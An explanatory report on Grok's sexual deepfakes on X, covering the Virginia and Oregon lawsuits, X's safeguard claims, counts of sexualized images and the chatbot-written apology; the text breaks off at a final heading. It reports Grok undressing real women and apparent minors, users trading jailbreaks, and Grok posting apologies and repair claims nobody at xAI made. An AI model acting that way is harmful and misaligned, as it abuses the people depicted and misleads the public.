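# Grok's Sexual Deepfakes: What X and xAI Said They Fixed and What Virginia and Oregon Allege

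## What are Grok, X and the safeguards in dispute?

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures. Many people use it through X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns both Grok and X, alleging that the announcement and other safety statements misled consumers.

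The announcement came after weeks in which X users had Grok turn photographs of other people, mostly women and some apparently children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million of these images in eleven days. Oregon cites that estimate, and Silverman (2026) reported it for Newsweek in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Users could reach the image tools in several ways, so whether X's announcement was accurate depends a good deal on which version of Grok it covered.

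### The routes to Grok's image tools

The most public way to use Grok is through its X account, @Grok. An X user replies to somebody's post, tags the account and asks for a change to the picture, and Grok answers in the same thread. X also has a Grok chat tab in its app and website, which the company calls "Grok in X". Standalone Grok is a separate app and website that people can use without X. All of these options existed before the scandal. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) listed X, the mobile app and the Grok website as ways to reach the new image generator in August 2025.

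Grok's developer, then called xAI, announced an application programming interface (API) for its image and video generator on 28 January 2026, two weeks after X's statement. An API lets another company's software send requests to the model and get pictures back, so people may use the generator through other apps without opening X or Grok. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) names fal, ComfyUI, Invideo, Flora and HeyGen as partners, and Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image* gives developers instructions for calling the image model through Cloudflare's service.

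SpaceX counts about 550 million monthly active users across Grok and X, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features, according to company filings that Oregon cites.

All of these routes can use the same model, but each has its own code around it, and engineers can put a safeguard in either place. If they train the model to decline a request, or put a filter directly in front of the image generator, the limit applies wherever the request comes from. A limit in the code that handles replies to the Grok account applies only to those replies.

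On 14 January, X announced a ban on editing images that covered "the Grok account", and a block on generating certain images in places where they are illegal, which covered the Grok account and "Grok in X". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quoted this wording for Deutsche Welle. Neither measure, as worded, extended to standalone Grok. Virginia alleges that users could still make nonconsensual sexualized images in the standalone app and website, as *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reported for the Associated Press. That allegation could be true even if X did what it announced.

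### Grok Imagine and spicy mode

The generator behind the dispute is Grok Imagine, which xAI launched at the start of August 2025 for paying subscribers. It made still images from typed or spoken requests and turned images into short videos with sound. Subscribers could also animate their own uploaded pictures, according to TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*.

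One of its settings, spicy mode, permitted sexual content. An xAI employee, Mati Roy, said so publicly before the launch, writing on X that "Grok Imagine videos have a spicy mode that can do nudity". A second post said the tool would make photorealistic videos of people. Roy later deleted both posts, but PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) preserved the first. Early users found nudity somewhat tricky to generate, but possible. PetaPixel also found signs of extra limits on pictures of real people, but could not establish what they were.

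Consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission within weeks. Consumer Federation of America's letter, *Spicy Grok Request for Investigation Consumer Coalition* (2025), quoted Roy's post and a journalist's comparison of Grok with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, rival video generators that had safeguards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), joined 13 other organizations in asking the commission to investigate. EPIC explained that the spicy option appeared once a user turned on an adult-content setting, and that xAI did not then offer it for uploaded photographs. The tool could still produce nude images resembling particular people.

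That detail about uploads does not fit well with some descriptions of the lawsuits. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states allege spicy mode lets a user make an existing photograph of a person sexual or nude. Silverman describes Oregon's complaint more narrowly, as alleging that the mode turned AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. xAI may have widened the mode after August 2025, or Stanciuc's summary may combine two features. Press coverage in January often used "spicy mode" as a name for the whole scandal. But asking the Grok account to edit a stranger's photograph is different from choosing a setting in Grok Imagine, and evidence about one does not show what the other could do.

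Virginia says image generation and editing reached all Grok users in December 2025. The state's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product and marketed a mode "built to produce nudity". Virginia also cites older advertising in which xAI promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. That slogan was about a chatbot's answers, so it is weaker evidence about pictures than Roy's post. SpaceX told investors in a May 2026 filing, quoted by MLex (2026), that the mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

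### Who owns Grok and X

xAI bought X effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, gives both dates and treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. When X made its announcement on 14 January 2026, xAI owned both the platform and the chatbot, and SpaceX had not yet bought xAI.

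xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported for Engadget in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October, Musk said the business would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The Oregon Department of Justice still calls the AI and social media subsidiaries xAI in the announcement of its suit, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026).

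SpaceX is now the parent company. Stanciuc describes SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. as the company that houses the AI laboratory, Grok and the X platform, while X Corp. remains a separate legal entity. Oregon sued SpaceX (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.), SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and X Corp.

### Nudification, NCII and CSAM

Nudification means using AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear undressed or nearly so. North Carolina Attorney General Jeff Jackson used the phrase "digitally undress" for this in the state Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026).

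Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the broader term for nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, whether the images come from AI or a camera. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, regardless of consent, and includes AI-generated imagery where the law covers it.

An explicit image shows nudity or sexual acts, while a sexualized image may show a person in a bikini, in underwear or in a sexual pose. X's January statement covered revealing clothing "such as bikinis", so it applied to sexualized images that aren't explicit. When SpaceXSI answered the lawsuits in November, it told Silverman that its protections are meant to block every request for "explicit images of minors or real people". A picture of a real adult in a bikini could therefore break the January promise without being covered by the November one.

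### Where a safeguard can act

Suppose a user sees a stranger's photograph on X and asks the Grok account to change what the person is wearing. Several safeguards could stop the request or limit the damage. They typically apply in roughly the following order, though it varies between systems.

The first safeguard is written policy, which is in place before a user types anything. X states that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policies prohibit the sexual exploitation of children. Such rules give the companies grounds to suspend accounts and may deter users who don't want to lose theirs, but they cannot block an image. Consumers also read published policies and may rely on them, which is why Oregon cites these as assurances that it alleges the platforms did not honor.

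Other safeguards restrict access by account or location. In January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which Kapoor describes as a way to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. A payment record does make a user easier to trace, but the restriction doesn't screen requests, so a subscriber can pass it whatever they ask for. Virginia's complaint alleges that the change "simply made that generation profitable". A geoblock, which restricts users in certain places, leaves the tool unchanged everywhere else. An image made in a permitted country can still appear on screens in a restricted one unless X also withholds the post there.

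A prompt classifier is a separate model that screens a request before Grok makes an image, so it can stop an openly abusive request with little computation. But the wording of a request contains little information about the person in the photograph. A request to change someone's clothes may be ordinary shopping. *Grok Imagine*, xAI's page for developers, advertises "virtual try-on", in which a shop combines a customer's photograph with a garment and gets back a video of the customer wearing it. The same words might be harmless when an adult uses a picture of herself but abusive when the picture is of a schoolgirl. A classifier that also examines the photograph does better, but it still cannot determine whether the person agreed.

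The request then reaches the chatbot, which is given a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, before every conversation. Engineers can rewrite these instructions quickly and vary them between routes to the chatbot. But the model can misjudge how to apply them, and the instructions themselves can steer it wrong. According to Virginia, xAI's published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. That default is risky for a tool that edits photographs of strangers, because it settles doubtful cases in favor of the person asking. It does have an innocent reading, since adults call each other girls and a chatbot that treats every user as a suspect is tiresome.

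Trained refusals come from rewarding a model during training for declining certain requests. The model then tends to decline them wherever it is used, including in outside apps, but unusual wording, known as a jailbreak, can defeat this tendency. Virginia alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks and that Musk's companies failed to deal with them promptly. In systems where a chatbot passes requests to a separate image generator, the chatbot's refusals don't change what the generator can produce, so they have no effect on requests that bypass the chatbot.

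An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the best place to catch an innocent-looking request that produced an abusive image. Nudity is comparatively easy to detect. It is harder to judge age, particularly near eighteen, or to tell a real face from an invented one when the user supplied no photograph. The operator also has to choose how strict to make the classifier, because a stricter setting blocks more abuse but also more acceptable images, such as swimwear advertisements. Even small error rates matter at scale, since a filter that misses one abusive request in a hundred will pass ten thousand in every million.

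SpaceXSI says that its classifiers screen every prompt before generation and check every output afterward. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering of prompts and outputs. The two accounts may concern different times, since the company was describing its system in November 2026 and the state's case goes back to the design and launch. A system that checks every image can also still miss abusive ones. Oregon also says that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) before release, independent evaluation and effective monitoring of new bypass methods. Developers use these measures to find out whether their filters work, not to block images directly.

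The last safeguard is removal. X can delete a post, suspend the account and notify the police, and it said in January that it removed CSAM and nonconsensual nudity. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, has also required removal on request since May 2026, a deadline the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General noted that January. But removal depends on someone finding the post, and by then other people may have saved the picture. The Oregon Department of Justice said that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later. Deleting posts from X also doesn't remove a picture that someone made in standalone Grok and sent to a classmate by text message.

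## What did Grok produce in December 2025 and January 2026, and why?

The Grok account posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that nearly two thirds of them were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

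### How the requests spread

Grok could edit photographs on X well before December 2025. Premium subscribers could tag Grok's account and have it create or edit an image from about August 2024, according to a class action summarized in ClassAction.org's *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. By April 2025, X's mobile app also let people edit a picture in someone else's post through a long-press menu, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, traces the abuse to June or July 2025, months before it made headlines, relying on what a New York Times reporter said on a podcast.

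In the last week of December, X added an edit button to pictures on its website. Users typed a change and got the new picture back in seconds. The button was on by default, with no way to opt out and no notice to the person whose picture it was, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Edits were posted as replies (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Musk advertised the tool on 25 December with a video of someone adding two children to a photo of a couple. CCDH dates the launch to 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, but users were already complaining about the button on the 24th. CCDH's eleven-day period therefore seems to leave out the button's first few days.

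People mostly made requests to the Grok account in other people's threads. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that about 95 percent were replies, nearly all from someone other than the author of the original post. Those figures cover every use of Grok, including questions. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images.

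Grok's public replies showed the altered picture to the person in it and showed everyone else reading the thread that the request had worked. Lawfare pointed out that the target received a notification for each response, so every new image was a further act of harassment. Bouchaud found threads in which teenagers, most of them apparently girls, posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for an innocent change, and male users then replied with sexual requests.

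The volume jumped on 31 December, the day Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The edit button had been available for most of the quieter nine days, so it alone doesn't explain the jump. Musk's posts fit the timing better. They probably amplified an existing trend, since Bouchaud's collection begins on 25 December and the trend was clear by New Year's Day.

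On 31 December the Grok account apologized for generating sexualized images of young girls, according to Defector's *Who's Responsible for Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot*. By 5 January the story had reached the trade press. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against its own acceptable use policy, and that some of them later came down. Malwarebytes' *Grok apologizes for creating image of young girls in “sexualized attire”* (2026) said the episode may have violated US law on child sexual abuse material.

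Governments reacted within days. French ministers reported X to prosecutors on 2 January, and India gave the platform 72 hours to describe its corrective measures (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January.

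### Who the targets were

Most of the targets were women, and most were not famous. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and only 6 percent of all images showed a public figure the software could identify. The Times found influencers, musicians and actresses alongside everyday users. CCDH's sample included pop singers, the deputy prime minister of Sweden and Kamala Harris, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some users picked targets mainly to be cruel. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mentions a Holocaust survivor and a woman an immigration agent had just killed.

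Most of the people making the requests appear to have been men. Bouchaud estimated the share at about 83 percent, using both faces in profile pictures and first names. This is a rough estimate that covers only a minority of users, because fewer than a third of the accounts had a visible face and a similar share had a recognizable first name.

Bloomberg interviewed several of the women for a story that also ran in The Star as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). On New Year's Day, a 23-year-old pre-med student found that two strangers had used Grok to sexualize a picture she had posted of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. She and her friends reported the images and got no answer. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no rule violation. A costume performer who publishes erotica told Bloomberg that some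 users treated her work as permission to do whatever they liked with her picture. She had posted a notice refusing consent and tried blocking the account, but said "nothing works."

Complaining to the chatbot didn't reliably help either. Ashley St. Clair, who has sued over images of herself, recalled in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok generated replies saying that she did not consent and that it would stop, then produced more images. Such a reply has no effect on the next user's request unless the company connects it to a block on the person's photographs.

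### Four counts and their definitions

Nearly all the numbers in later reports and lawsuits come from four measurements. CCDH estimated totals from a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced the results in a table. The Times got a count of all the account's images from the analytics company Tweet Binder and used software to classify some of them. Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models describe each picture in a collection, then checked 100 by hand. Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed the account's output for a single day.

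| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000, from about 4.6 million | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million; 0.5%, or about 23,000, appearing to show children |
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | Total: 31 December–8 January; share: 1–7 January | 525,000, from over 4.4 million | Images containing women that a second AI model classed as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
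| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December–1 January | About 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%; separately, 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing |
| Genevieve Oh (The Star) | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Images the Grok account posted that day | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour; 85% of Grok's images overall |

The gap between the Times's 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million comes almost entirely from their definitions. The two totals, 4.4 million and 4.6 million images, are within about 5 percent of each other, and CCDH's period was two days longer. But the Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative, while CCDH counted men, women and children and included anybody in swimwear. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count under CCDH's definition but not the Times's, as would any photorealistic picture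 of a man in swimwear at the beach.

Bouchaud's 53 percent falls between the other two shares, but it describes an earlier period. The collection ended on 1 January, one day after the surge began, and included only images still public on 2 January, so it left out anything X or a user had already deleted. Bouchaud did not filter the images by content, but also did not describe them as a random sample and warned against generalizing from them. The 53 percent is good evidence that sexualized images were already common at the turn of the year, but it shouldn't be multiplied by 4.6 million.

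Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 is harder to reconcile with the others. CCDH's three million works out at about 11,400 an hour over eleven days, and the Times's 1.8 million at about 8,300 over nine. A stricter definition cannot explain the difference, because Oh's share, 85 percent, is the highest of the four. If that share applied to the same day as the hourly figure, the account was posting only about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, against an average of more than 20,000 in the Times's count. Either 5–6 January was an unusually quiet day or Oh's collection missed much of the output. Either way, 6,700 is more likely to be too low than too high as an average for the whole period.

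Oh also found that the other five leading sites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, about one eighty-fifth of the figure for X. The comparison isn't exact, because the figure for X included "sexually suggestive" images and the one for the other sites may not have, but even a large adjustment would leave a gap. Common Sense Media and Lawfare later described the X figure as 6,700 *requests* an hour, but Oh counted images that the account had posted.

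Two counts from the first days are much smaller, but they don't contradict the millions because neither was meant to cover the whole account. Reuters looked at public requests for ten minutes on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, Fatimah reported. That is a rate of about 600 an hour for one kind of request, and it counts attempts, not results. The AI detection company Copyleaks estimated roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed, and called that estimate conservative.

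None of the large counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, as Engadget noted, so its estimate of three million sexualized images includes images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. It is therefore not an estimate of nonconsensual deepfakes. The number of victims could also be much smaller than the number of images, because users often made several versions of the same photograph.

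All four counts also cover only what the Grok account posted publicly, so they exclude images that people made in the standalone app or on the Grok website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. Nobody outside the company has a count of such images.

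### Working through the CCDH figures

CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, which scales up to 3,002,712 on X, so each sampled image represented about 231. Over eleven days, the total averages about 190 sexualized images a minute. Engadget gives the end of the period as 9 January, but eleven days starting on 29 December, counting both ends, finish on 8 January.

The estimate for children rests on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 in the sample that appeared to show sexualized children, or 0.5 percent, which scales up to 23,338 images, about one every 41 seconds. A different random sample of 20,000 would probably have given a different count. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 0.00505 and *n* at 20,000, that is 0.0005, or about ten images in the sample. The usual 95 percent range is roughly two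 standard errors each way, or about 81 to 121 images, which scales up to about 19,000 to 28,000, or 20 percent either way. The same calculation for all sexualized images gives a range of only about 1 percent either way, because the sample contained 12,995 of them.

These ranges account only for sampling error. CCDH used an AI tool to find sexualized images, and a spokesperson told South West Londoner that people had manually reviewed the sample. Because sexualized images of children were a small share of the sample, even a few mistakes in judging age could change the estimate substantially. If a reviewer mistook one in 500 of the sexualized adults for a child, that would add about 26 images, a quarter of the 101. The reviewer might also mistake teenagers for adults, which would lower the estimate.

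Bouchaud's data give a rough check on CCDH's figure of 23,000. About 2 percent of Bouchaud's sample, some 400 images, showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualized. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 showing young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's share, and at that rate the 4.6 million images from the eleven days would include about 7,000. The two studies covered different days and used different definitions, and Bouchaud's review would have missed children whom the software judged to be older than 18. The 23,000 is therefore best read as a rough estimate in the tens of thousands, and it might be a few times too high.

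### Why so many requests succeeded

Critics blame the combination of easy editing and an instant audience. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok was free and had a built-in distribution system. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, made a similar point to the Times, contrasting Grok with older nudification tools, whose users had to find the site, upload a photograph and then post the result. On X, the photograph, the tool and the target's followers were already in one place. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the account's image features were initially free with daily limits. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argued that X had also had problems with such material for years.

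Ease of use explains why so many people asked Grok for deepfakes, but the lawsuits attribute its compliance to xAI's decision to allow sexual content. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm representing three minors, alleges in *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026) that xAI designed Grok to create explicit content, used spicy mode to attract users and declined to adopt the child-protection measures that every other major AI company uses. An earlier class action alleges that the deepfakes would never have existed with standard safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*.

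However, a developer can evidently allow erotica and still refuse edits that undress real people. In January 2026 OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, yet when Bloomberg asked ChatGPT about such edits, it replied that it could not change real people's clothing into sexualized attire. The lack of a limit on editing real people is therefore a better explanation for the January images than spicy mode.

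Riana Pfefferkorn, an outside expert, gave xAI some benefit of the doubt. She told PBS that effective safeguards are difficult to build, that users find creative ways around them, and that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. Her points are true in general, but users don't seem to have needed creativity here. Bouchaud found plain words about clothing among the most common terms in the image requests, and a simple prompt filter could have caught many of those. The drop to below 10 percent by mid-January also suggests that xAI could reduce the problem quickly once it tried, though some of that drop may have come from the paywall, which changed who was asking as well as what Grok would do.

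The lawsuits also allege a financial motive. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted on 6 January that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, so the post is consistent with the accusation that X benefited from them but does not establish that anybody planned it.

### What the published instructions said

Virginia's complaint and the lawyers for the three minors both cite the line in xAI's system prompt about assuming good intent. *Safety Instructions*, posted by the GitHub user pre63, contains what appears to be a full copy of the Grok 4 chatbot's instructions, last updated on 9 December 2025, about two weeks before the edit button appeared. The full line is: "Assume good intent and don't make worst-case assumptions without evidence." The remark about "teenage" and "girl" follows as an example, as does a remark that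 AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent.

The same instructions forbade helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions". But they set a high threshold for refusing, since the chatbot was to decline only when a request showed "clear intent", and people who ask for a change of clothes in a photograph rarely state a criminal purpose. xAI applied the same threshold more widely. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, described the company's most basic safeguard as training and instructing its models to decline requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm.

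For images of adults, the list of forbidden activities may matter more than the line about good intent. The list covers child exploitation, violent crime, hacking, weapons, drugs and attacks on infrastructure, but not sexual images of real adults made without their consent. The instructions also told the chatbot not to enforce any additional content policies, so a chatbot that followed them literally would have had no stated reason to refuse a request for such an image. However, they explicitly permitted only "fictional adult sexual content", and an altered photograph of a real woman is hard to call fictional.

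The earlier class action quotes a different published version, with the instruction that outside certain stated policies "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". It omits the word "fictional", which makes it worse for xAI. Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who is taking legal action against xAI over sexualized images, relies on the same line, according to the news aggregator AInauten.

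It is not publicly known whether any of these lines governed the image tool. On its GitHub page, xAI says the published prompts are for the Grok chat assistant and the account on X, and does not mention the image generator. The copied instructions told the chatbot that it could edit images when a user asked, so they may still have affected which requests it passed on. But that copy is for the chat assistant, and the pictures in the CCDH and Times counts came from the account on X, which may have had other instructions. A request that went straight to the generator through the edit button might not have involved the chatbot's instructions.

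xAI's published prompts may also differ from the ones it was running. In July 2025, xAI blamed a system prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this prompt contained a line that didn't appear anywhere in the published history, and concluded that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and not keeping up. The public file therefore can't prove whether a particular line was in use in late December. xAI's records of the instructions in force, and of which requests reached the generator, could settle the question.

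## Did X or xAI apologise?

X and xAI do not appear to have apologized in their own names for the images, in January 2026 or since, although unpublished letters to governments might contain an apology. The Grok chatbot, prompted by an X user, wrote the apology that news outlets reported at New Year.

An xAI employee wrote that the team was looking at tighter guardrails. X Safety, the account X uses to announce safety measures, threatened to punish users who asked for illegal images. Musk joked about the trend and later accused critics of wanting censorship. None of these comments included an apology to the people in the pictures.

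### The apology a user requested

On 28 December, Grok produced a sexualized image of two young girls at the request of an account that X later suspended. Another user asked Grok how old the girls looked, and Grok estimated that they were in their early to mid teens. The user asked about the legal consequences, and on 30 December the Grok account listed penalties under US federal law. The user then asked for a "heartfelt apology note". The London Economic reported this sequence in *Grok says ‘Meesa so sorry’ for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026).

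The resulting note opened "Dear Community" and ended "Sincerely, Grok". It expressed deep regret, mentioned possible violations of US law, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". The Daily Beast dates it to Wednesday, 31 December, while The London Economic's copy is dated 1 January. Time zones probably explain the difference.

Most of the note's contents were already in the thread. The girls' ages were Grok's own estimate, and the remark about US law repeated its answer to the user's legal question. The main new claim was that xAI was reviewing the matter, and nothing in the thread supported it. Grok produces text that plausibly follows from its input, such as a request, earlier posts or search results. A promise to investigate is a standard part of an apology, so the model would probably have included one whether or not xAI had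 opened a review.

Another user soon asked for "a defiant non-apology", and the same account posted that the image was "just pixels" and that people who couldn't handle innovation should "maybe log off". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces both the apology and this reply. On 2 January, yet another user had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic Star Wars character. The apology is no better evidence of xAI's position than the defiant reply.

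After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Musk himself had blamed the model for this weakness. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) quotes him calling Grok "too eager to please and easy to manipulate".

On 2 January, the Grok account posted a second text, telling a user who had spent days flagging images that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot wrote this one too, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children*. But it is harder to dismiss because, as Insurance Journal noticed, it echoed an earlier post by Parsa Tajik, an xAI employee, who had written that "the team is looking into further tightening" the guardrails. Grok may therefore have been repeating Tajik's statement, with "looking into" strengthened to "urgently fixing".

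Grok may also have been repeating news reports. Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’* says another reply that day cited "recent reports from sources like The Guardian" as the basis for the lapses. News outlets then quoted Grok as confirming what the press had already reported.

Any changes xAI made had little visible effect at first. On 6 January, four days after the "urgently fixing" post, WIRED counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various levels of undress that the Grok account had published in under five minutes, as Techdirt noted.

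### How the note became news

Many outlets treated these texts as company statements. Reuters reported on 2 January that Grok "said" lapses had led to the images, in a story that CP24 also ran as *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026). CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called the same text an "admission", and The Daily Beast's headline attributed it to X. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned that a user had asked for the apology, but only below the headline. A Los Angeles Times story carried by ArcaMax noted that xAI had not immediately responded, then continued, "Its chatbot posted an apology." Readers could easily have thought the chatbot was speaking for the company.

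The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argued that this coverage misinformed readers by suggesting that somebody at xAI had identified the problem and was dealing with it. The company's actual reply to Reuters was an email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* reports receiving the same answer. According to KEYT, xAI sent that email automatically in reply to all press inquiries, so it was not a considered denial about these images. Bloomberg got no response, and neither did the New York Times three weeks later. Reuters eventually changed its headline.

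Techdirt overcorrects, though, in writing that there was "no evidence at all" that Musk or xAI saw any failure or was changing anything. Tajik's post is some evidence, and so is the disappearance of the media tab, the gallery of pictures on Grok's profile. Gizmodo says X eventually disabled the tab after it filled with abusive images.

Reporters also had reason to take the Grok account seriously, because xAI had used it for a real apology six months earlier. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, the account carried a statement from the xAI team that began "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, judged that the apology posts appeared to be an official statement and not generated text. In them, xAI blamed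 a specific software update. xAI took Grok offline for a time and removed the instructions it held responsible, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

In its July statement, xAI expressed regret, admitted a fault, explained the cause and described a fix. The New Year note looked similar, but no xAI employee appears to have written or endorsed it. xAI is partly to blame for the confusion because it used the same account for official statements and for posts the chatbot wrote at users' request.

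### What staff and X Safety said

Tajik's post was the closest any named employee came to an acknowledgment in the first days. It was a casual reply to one user that began "Hey! Thanks for flagging." Tajik implied that the guardrails were too loose and that someone might tighten them, but expressed no regret and gave no timetable.

Musk was the first to state X's formal position, on the weekend of 3–4 January. A user had compared Grok to a writing tool, arguing that the person holding it decides what gets written. Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X Safety then quoted his post and repeated the warning in nearly the same words, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). X Safety also listed X's measures against illegal content, including removal, permanent suspension and,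 where necessary, cooperation with the authorities.

The warning had some basis, because users chose the targets and typed the requests, and X took down some of the posts and suspended some of the people responsible, as Landymore reported. But comparing this to uploading a picture leaves out what Grok did. Someone who uploads an abusive picture already has it, whereas X's own chatbot made these pictures and X's own account published them. The writing-tool comparison has the same flaw, because Grok, unlike a pen, drew strangers' bodies on request and posted the results under their photographs.

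The statement also covered only illegal content. Much of the outcry concerned altered pictures of adults in bikinis, which are not illegal everywhere, so X could fully enforce the warning and still leave many of them up. The statement admitted no lapse in the safeguards and promised no change to Grok.

X kept using this statement as its answer even after it put the image tools behind the paywall. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and the BBC asked for comment, X pointed to the early-January post, according to the BBC text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

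### What Musk said

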